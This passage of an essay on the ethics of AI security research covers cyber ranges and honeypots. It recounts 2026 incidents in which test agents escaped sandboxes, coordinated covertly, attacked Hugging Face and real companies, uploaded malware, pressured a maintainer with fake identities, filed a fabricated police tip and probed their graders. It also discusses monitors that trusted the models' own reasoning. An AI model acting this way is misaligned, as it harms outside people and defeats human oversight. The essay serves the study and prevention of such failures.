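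The disclosure figures suggest that some of the flagged workflows were hardly in use. The researchers prioritized the 187 of 343 new cases whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a record of a successful run. The other 156 presumably had neither. Among the 187 priority cases, 102 offered no private way to report a flaw. The researchers formally reported the remaining 85 and received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

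A maintainer's decision to fix a flaw is better evidence than a program's warning, because the maintainer knows the settings that outsiders can't see. It doesn't prove that an attack would have worked, since adding a check may be easier than investigating. But some reports led to important fixes. Google, for example, corrected an official example workflow that more than 100 other projects had copied or closely adapted, by the researchers' count.

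Static analysis also has an ethical advantage, because it let Wang and colleagues survey thousands of strangers' projects without attacking any of them. A sensible next step would be to copy a random sample of the flagged workflows into temporary repositories and attack the copies. The copies would lack the original owners' secrets and private settings, but the test would show how many of the paths can be exploited.

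### Decoys that record real attackers

In all these studies the researchers play the attacker, so the results depend on which attacks they think to try. The security company Zenity complains that the field is "mainly observing ourselves". Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoys, known as honeypots, that the company's researchers set up to record what real attackers do.

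The decoys imitate AI systems that an organisation has left exposed to the internet, including model servers, agents and connectors. They contain no sensitive data. Zenity spread them across several cloud providers and regions, which helps distinguish attacks on a particular target from scans of the whole internet.

Attacks began almost immediately. Some attackers tried to exploit software flaws within a day of the flaws being published. Others tried to take over model servers and run their own programs at someone else's expense. In one case, the attackers directed an autonomous hacking agent at a live website.

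As that case shows, the main ethical problem with decoys is that an attacker may use one to harm somebody else, even though no customer's mailbox is exposed. Zenity Labs says that a decoy must be convincing enough to keep attackers interested, while its operators limit what a successful attack can reach. If the operators restrict it too much, attackers recognise it as a fake and the researchers learn almost nothing.

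Decoys can correct assumptions about which attacks are common, but only for the targets they imitate. Zenity's first findings mostly concern exposed servers and known software flaws, not instructions hidden in documents. This doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because an attacker who wants a particular company's emails will write to its employees and has no reason to visit a decoy server. Zenity also sells protection for AI systems, which gives it an interest in finding attacks, and its first account has few figures.

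### How to read the Zero Energy result

Simulations vary greatly in how much they simulate. AgentDojo's bank is a set of mock functions, while Zero Energy runs real Windows systems. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks and defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built it to resemble the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and deliberately left attackers no way in.

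Two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The models had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password for the research systems, without human help or internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

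The models achieved these perfect scores on a network that had automatic protection software but no person or AI watching for alarms or responding to them. In a company with a competent security team, 15 hours would give the defenders many chances to notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

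AISI had intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. The setup error, a mistake in a router's settings, let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems directly, though they still had no passwords. AISI describes this starting point as "assumed compromise", which in the earlier calculation means setting the chance of getting inside at 100%. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside an undefended network, but weak evidence that they could have got in from outside.

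Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. This complicates the argument that simulations contain only what their builders thought to include. A range built from real software can have accidental weaknesses, as a company's network can, and a capable attacker may find them.

Zero Energy also lacked an important Windows protection and the latest security updates, which probably made it easier to attack than a real network. But it had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, which may have made it harder. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better tools or a human guide might improve the models' performance. That is a reasonable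 claim about the models' skill, but it doesn't make the 100% success rate a minimum for attacks on real companies, where an intruder would also have to get in and avoid the defenders.

Peter Haigh is deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security. He said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the centre commonly sees. AISI plans to correct the error and to test attacks that start inside the network separately from those that start outside it.

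An organisation can get still closer to reality by attacking a copy of its own system. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search for flaws in a staging copy of its research platform, which staff use to try out changes. The models helped find several real problems, including a previously unknown flaw that let malicious users impersonate others. This approach finds errors that no invented company would contain, but it requires the owner's cooperation, which outside researchers often can't get.

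### Whether rankings carry over

Supporters of simulation can concede that success rates change on real systems and still argue that the ranking of defences stays the same, which is all a company needs to choose between them. Suppose that attacks succeed 40% of the time against one defence in simulation and 10% of the time against another. If real-world conditions cut both figures by the same proportion, attacks will still succeed four times as often against the first defence.

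The argument fails if the missing conditions affect one defence more than the other. In GitInject, for example, Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences on GitHub against nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes. All nine worked without a defence. Changing one setting, so that GitHub no longer left its credential on the temporary machine, reduced that number to six and did not interfere with any of five ordinary reviews. In a simulator that never contained the credential, the same change would seem to have no effect.

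A simulator also can't rank defences against attacks it never detects. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that the attack would fail in all 69 cases even without a defence, so their results can't be used to compare defences. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on AgentDojo suggest that a ranking can be unreliable even within a single simulation.

Evidence about models is more favourable to the argument. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of complete attack scenarios and on real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate on the scenarios was 59%, against 27% for the older one. On the real systems it led by 63% to 14% on easy challenges, 30% to 15% on medium ones and 39% to 17% on hard ones. The order was the same each time, although the size of the lead varied. Zero Energy also put the two models in that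 order.

This support is limited, because two models of such different ability are easy to rank, and a ranking of attackers may carry over to real systems better than a ranking of defences. GitInject tested its defences only on GitHub, so it can't show whether a ranking of defences carries over either. A direct test would run the same attacks against the same defences in a simulator and in temporary repositories, then compare the two rankings. It would need several attackers who adapt to each defence, and researchers could run it entirely on their own accounts.

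## Whether isolation keeps an attack away from outsiders

A simulation protects outsiders only while nothing gets out of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real organisations or people. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, Anthropic and its testing partner had relied on a barrier that did not exist, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

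All three were measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and had switched off some of the safeguards used in the versions sold to customers. Most academic attack research is smaller and uses weaker models, but it depends on the same assumption. A researcher who hijacks an agent to study prompt injection also creates an agent that attempts harmful actions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

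ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran the test on several models, including an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service inside the company that supplied software packages and was itself online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to work alone.

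The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to use AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

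Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private data to public pages. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also affected other organisations' customers by using four accounts on four other services, whose login details someone had already exposed online.

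The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they reasoned that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents had internet access again by 8 July.

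Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, although safeguards on AI models hampered its investigation, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its own systems on 20 July, a day after an alert about those systems, where agents had gained control of a research cluster.

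OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, so the incident is strong evidence that a capable agent can get past a barrier its owners trust. It is weaker evidence about a model on a disconnected laptop, which has no shared service to exploit.

### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six runs took place in an environment built by Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

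In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the last of the six, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

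The models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that batch, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no further cases as serious.

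The problem affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website from Irregular's environment, again because a fictional target had the same name as the site. An outside evaluator can make test results more independent, but one faulty setup can then expose the public to several companies' models.

### The internet access that AISI allowed

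AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. Its staff ran seven models in 122 runs across two cyber ranges, to compare the new range with the existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

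In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer, who refused, was in much the same position as the Linux developers who received flawed patches from the University of Minnesota, except that no researcher had planned the attempt.

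AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that some attempts came close to causing it and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. The finding leaves out smaller burdens, such as the time the maintainer spent dealing with fictitious people.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

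### Three rates that measure different things

Dividing the incidents by the number of tests gives very different results.

| Tests | Cases counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 runs | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,501 |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 1% to 4% |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but its tests were not necessarily 1,900 times as dangerous. Every AISI agent had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers all runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, some of which may not have had an open connection. If only a small fraction of those runs had one, Anthropic's rate among them would be much higher.

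The choice of total can greatly change the result. Dividing Anthropic's seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in its later search gives about one in 69 million. The incidents are almost the same, but the second total includes a vast number of transcripts from tests unrelated to hacking.

The organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any distinct action outside the test's limits, including registering accounts with outside companies. The test with the higher rate therefore did less known damage.

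Finally, the cases were not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs repeated one exercise with the same unlucky name, some AISI agents used what earlier agents had left behind, and OpenAI's 700 agents were cooperating. It would be wrong to count those 700 agents as separate failures, or to predict how many runs will go wrong in a new study by multiplying its number of runs by 8.2%.

Comparisons within AISI's test are somewhat more reliable, because the conditions were similar. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs. This suggests that the risk depends heavily on the model, although contact between Mythos 5 agents probably inflated that model's rate.

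### Why the agents attacked real targets

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were probably just difficult, but in others, according to METR, the vulnerability could not be exploited at all, which the test's creators had no easy way of knowing.

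The same problem appeared at Irregular, where some agents went looking online after failing to reach their simulated targets. At AISI, faulty instructions in several runs led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI also saw bad behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

Telling the models that they were offline made matters worse. A model told it has no internet access has reason to treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise, including a real company whose name matches the one in the exercise. In July, Anthropic therefore described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

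By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily in July on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

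Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A false statement about the internet can therefore be only part of the cause of an incident.

It is also unclear what the model understood in the AISI case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test.

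AISI could not at first say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. AISI followed its incident report in October with a second paper. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project.

Anthropic also rebuilt the malicious-package scenario as a simulation to see how its newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The results are encouraging, but they cannot show how the models would behave if they believed the target was real.

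Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was ample time for a human supervisor to step in. OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI detected its incident through general network security, three days after it began.

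### Harm from ordinary tests

An agent can cause trouble outside a test even when it has not been told to attack anything. On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, many of them in tasks unrelated to hacking. Some involved websites run by federal, state or local government agencies.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and ran commands on the server to finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In two other cases, Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. One began with an attempt to work out where a photograph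 had been taken, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

In the most troubling case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote in the police tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page had not described a suspect. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms.

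The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The department objected that its own safeguards did not make a fabricated witness statement less serious, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Engadget reported that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also interfered with government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. These cases resemble the *Agent Meltdowns* experiments, in which harmless tasks sometimes had real consequences. A rule requiring isolation only for cybersecurity tests would not have covered most of these cases. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

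### Safeguards adopted since July

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that the company now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These practices are more specific than the plans OpenAI and AISI announced, though the three overlap considerably.

The default is no internet access, and the only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, if it runs on the developer's servers. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a cyber range instead of granting it routinely. This rule would have prevented AISI's incident but not OpenAI's, because ExploitGym already had no direct connection. The rule also has to cover indirect routes. OpenAI has removed the package service from the agents' environment and is adding independent layers of network controls, so that compromising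 one service is not enough to reach the internet.

Before each evaluation, the testers must confirm that the sandbox is sealed. They should also have the model look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Trying to load an outside web page would probably have revealed the open connection at Irregular. Such checks are less reliable at catching unknown flaws, as OpenAI's experience shows. They also need to be repeated for each new model, because a more capable model may escape a sandbox that held a weaker one.

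Testers should confirm that every task has a solution. This is easy for a purpose-built exercise, where a person can check that the target is running and the flag is in place. It is much harder for a test like ExploitGym, which uses flaws that may not be exploitable, so the agent needs an acceptable way to give up on those tasks. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

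The instructions must set out which targets and actions are allowed, and state limits as orders instead of facts. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the barrier fails, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation supports this change, as does an OpenAI experiment. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

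That experiment also suggests that researchers can measure a model's skill without removing every restraint. They could switch off the filters that block hacking but keep the instructions about whose systems to leave alone. Instructions still can't replace a barrier, though. According to OpenAI, AISI had told its agents which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but had not explained how they could use the internet.

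Live monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past these precautions. Anthropic has built a program that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on records of the earlier incidents. Those designed to block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but another set, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's own reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors therefore need to check network traffic and actions, not just the model's account of them.

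OpenAI received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

If someone outside the test is affected, the testers have to tell them. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one when it published. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and worked with the company to notify users the agent had contacted. Prompt notice lets people change stolen passwords and look for other damage. But testers can only give notice once they know about an incident, and Anthropic was unaware of its January incident for about seven months.

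On 9 October, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must now deal with security incidents involving their models and tell the affected parties, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Individual organisations still set most of these rules. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions. It also promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices. Irregular was preparing a white paper on containing cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI planned to contribute. With a common standard, an evaluator that works for several developers could build one environment that satisfied them all.

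It would also need to cover people outside these partnerships. Anthropic's practices bind organisations to which it gives unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A university group that downloads a public model and removes its safety training has no such agreement, so its ethics board or a conference would have to ask the same questions.

### What internet access adds to a test

AISI argues that tests should allow internet access because real attackers have it. They search for information, download tools and communicate with other machines. A model tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with weak safeguards. That mistake could harm far more people than a test would affect.

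Internet access can also reveal behaviour that simulations miss. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not shown how far Mythos 5 would go. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. AISI says part of its purpose is to uncover this kind of behaviour.

But it learned this by putting at risk people who had not agreed to help. A volunteer who maintains free software has no more reason than anyone else to bear the risks of a government's test, and will probably never receive the results. Under the Menlo Report's principles, this is a problem of justice as well as consent.

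Researchers can get much of the benefit of internet access without an open connection. AISI allowed access so that agents could download tools, but researchers can install most of those tools in advance and save copies of the web pages an agent is likely to need. AISI's later test on Zero Energy ran without internet access and still clearly distinguished models that could take over the network from one that could not.

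A compromise is to let agents fetch particular things through a controlled service. OpenAI tried this, and agents escaped through the service. Every convenience added to a sandbox gives a capable agent more to exploit, so the list of permitted connections should be as short as the experiment allows.

Open internet access can also distort the results. ExploitGym is meant to test whether a model can exploit a vulnerability, but an agent that finds the answer online may score well without that skill. The added realism is useful only for measuring what an attacker could achieve by any available means.

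For most academic attack research, the case for internet access is very weak, because a mock mailbox doesn't need it. The case is stronger for institutes that assess the most capable models before release, but after July 2026 they cannot reasonably call the risk minimal when they switch safeguards off. They should have to explain what they will learn from the connection that they could not learn offline, restrict it to that purpose, and have someone ready to end the run.

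### Who is responsible for the damage

People chose the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, removed the safeguards, connected the package service and restarted the runs after the first takeover. OpenAI described the attack as one of the "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true only of its individual steps. Researchers are responsible for the risks they create through such choices, as well as for the results they intend.

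Responsibility is harder to divide when two organisations are involved. Irregular built the environment with the open connection. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards, wrote that the environment was offline and did not verify this. Either could have discovered the mistake. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for preventing accidents, because neither side can leave the checking to the other, but it does not settle who should compensate the companies whose systems Claude entered.

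Some of the victims had weak passwords or exposed login details. That helps explain how the agents got in, but it doesn't mean the victims consented to an experiment.

Requests from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, included $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences and the release of details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has published a detailed technical account and given Hugging Face's security staff access to its restricted programme for defensive work.

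On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

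California cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

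The incidents at Irregular and AISI support Pusateri's point that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that OpenAI took enough care. The state's claim that the attack was foreseeable looks strongest for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that something had taken over the package service and had already linked an earlier alert to ExploitGym. In OpenAI's defence, the agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw, and the managers who handled the takeover did not understand how extensively the agents were communicating. But OpenAI did not have to predict the exact flaw to foresee that agents that had broken out once might try again.

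The penalties may matter less than the other remedies. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, a court order could force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which would make some of the voluntary safeguards legal duties.

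Such a suit could discourage companies from looking for incidents or admitting to them. METR's investigators similarly worried that their own report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this had influenced some of their drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Compulsory notice reduces the risk that companies will hide incidents, because they can no longer lawfully avoid criticism by keeping quiet about the ones they find. But a company still has a reason not to search its records, unless the law also requires it to monitor its tests.

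## The arguments for publishing and for withholding attack tools

A researcher can develop an attack entirely inside a sandbox without harming anyone, and still put people at risk by publishing her code. The researcher who studied the email assistant could publish a description of the weakness, the text of her malicious email, or a program that writes a new email for each target. Other researchers would learn most of what they need from the description. The program would also let someone with no technical knowledge steal an office's messages.

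### The case for release

Other people can check a result properly only if they can repeat it. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, describe MAPTA, a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in web applications and confirms each one by exploiting it. They object that Google's flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, remains closed, so outsiders can neither verify its results nor build on them. They were able to test MAPTA on 104 practice targets because the security company XBOW had published them, and MAPTA broke into 76.9% of them. They released their own code and results, along with repairs for 43 targets that had gone out of date.

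A published tool also lets people test their own systems before criminals attack them. David and Gervais ran MAPTA on local copies of ten popular open-source applications and found 19 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. A volunteer project can afford that but probably can't afford a team of professional testers. If such tools circulated only among large companies and their contacts, students and small firms would have to build their own or go without.

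Supporters of release add that secrecy protects nobody if attackers already have the method. David and Gervais give this as their main ethical reason for publishing. They write that attackers "likely possess similar capabilities or are actively developing them", but offer no evidence of how many do. Publishing also helps attackers who are still developing a tool, because they can save months by downloading a finished one. MAPTA comes with guidance on ethical use and defensive-only settings, but a criminal can ignore the guidance and edit the source code.

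David and Gervais treated the individual flaws more cautiously than the tool. They told the maintainers first and kept the exploitation techniques private until patches were available. This makes sense because a maintainer can fix a particular flaw, but no single fix would make MAPTA harmless.

### The case for withholding

Coordinated disclosure protects users when publication follows a repair, but many AI weaknesses have no complete repair. Variations of a blocked attack may still work, as one did after OpenAI blocked the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT. A tool that produces variations automatically could stay useful long after any agreed delay. Downloadable models are even harder to protect, because the developer can't update the copies on other people's machines.

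One attack may also work on several products. If it does, a researcher who publishes once a single vendor is ready exposes the other vendors' customers, unless something like Longpre and Appel's coordination centre has warned those vendors.

Finally, people who could not have built an attack tool can still use one. Turning a research paper into a working attack takes reading, programming and much trial and error, and many would-be attackers give up or never start. A program with clear instructions removes most of that work.

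AI models may be weakening this last barrier. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* notes that developers train models on public blog posts, code and conference talks, so a model can learn a technique written up for specialists. Its author thinks that sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, but doubts that this will remain true for long. If a model can turn a description into working code, withholding the code achieves less and publishing the description becomes riskier.

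### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce convincing fake text. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also drew on computer security to argue for full release. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned both sides against assuming that the lessons of software bugs applied to AI. They set out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

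How much publishing helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read research at all, how much more they need before an attack works, and how easily they can turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Publishing a new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, while publishing finished code also helps people with very little skill.

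Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument, since every group could make it and then everybody would publish. They suggest asking instead which decision the researcher would want the whole field to make.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. The stakes of the decision depend on how severe the harm could be.

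Ordinary software bugs do well by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do badly because a flaw may have to be fixed one building at a time. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system.

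Attacks on AI systems can resemble either case. The email assistant might leak data because its display software loads images from any address, as in the leak disclosed in 2023. Another researcher might have a jailbreak that works on several commercial models and several downloadable ones.

| Factor | Image-loading bug in one assistant | Jailbreak that works across models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite possibly, since the behaviour is easy to test | Some experts would, but most people would not |
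| Could they use a published tool? | Yes, until the vendor fixes the bug | Yes, perhaps just by copying text |
| Would publication bring more help? | A little, because the vendor can fix it alone | Yes, because many groups study the problem |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, block images from unknown addresses | Only in part, because variations may still work |
| Can it reach everyone? | Yes, if the vendor runs the software | No, because old downloaded copies remain in use |

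Whether to release the tool for the image bug depends mostly on timing. Before the repair, the tool endangers every user of the assistant, but afterwards it is nearly harmless, and makers of other assistants can use it to check their own display software. Waiting helps much less with the jailbreak, so the researcher has to think about what to release and to whom. Her decision also depends on how much harm the jailbreak could do. If it only gets a book-club chatbot to reveal the endings of novels, she can publish it with a clear conscience.

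Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mainly of AI misused against people, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A software patch can't fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Defenders may have better options against attacks on AI systems, because those attacks target software. The framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which Shevlane and Dafoe say could outweigh a loss of security.

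### A simple inequality

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but a short one captures the comparison once the other benefits are included. Let *D* be the harm that defenders prevent because of the release, *S* the value of its other benefits, and *A* the extra harm that attackers do because of it. Release does more good than harm when

*D* + *S* > *A*

Each term measures a change from what would have happened without the release, which affects the argument that attackers already have the method. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would use a published jailbreak tool for 200 harmful acts, that defenders who studied it would prevent 120, and that the scientific benefit is worth as much as preventing 30. If attackers and defenders could have done none of this without the tool, the benefits total 150 and the harm 200, so the researcher should withhold it.

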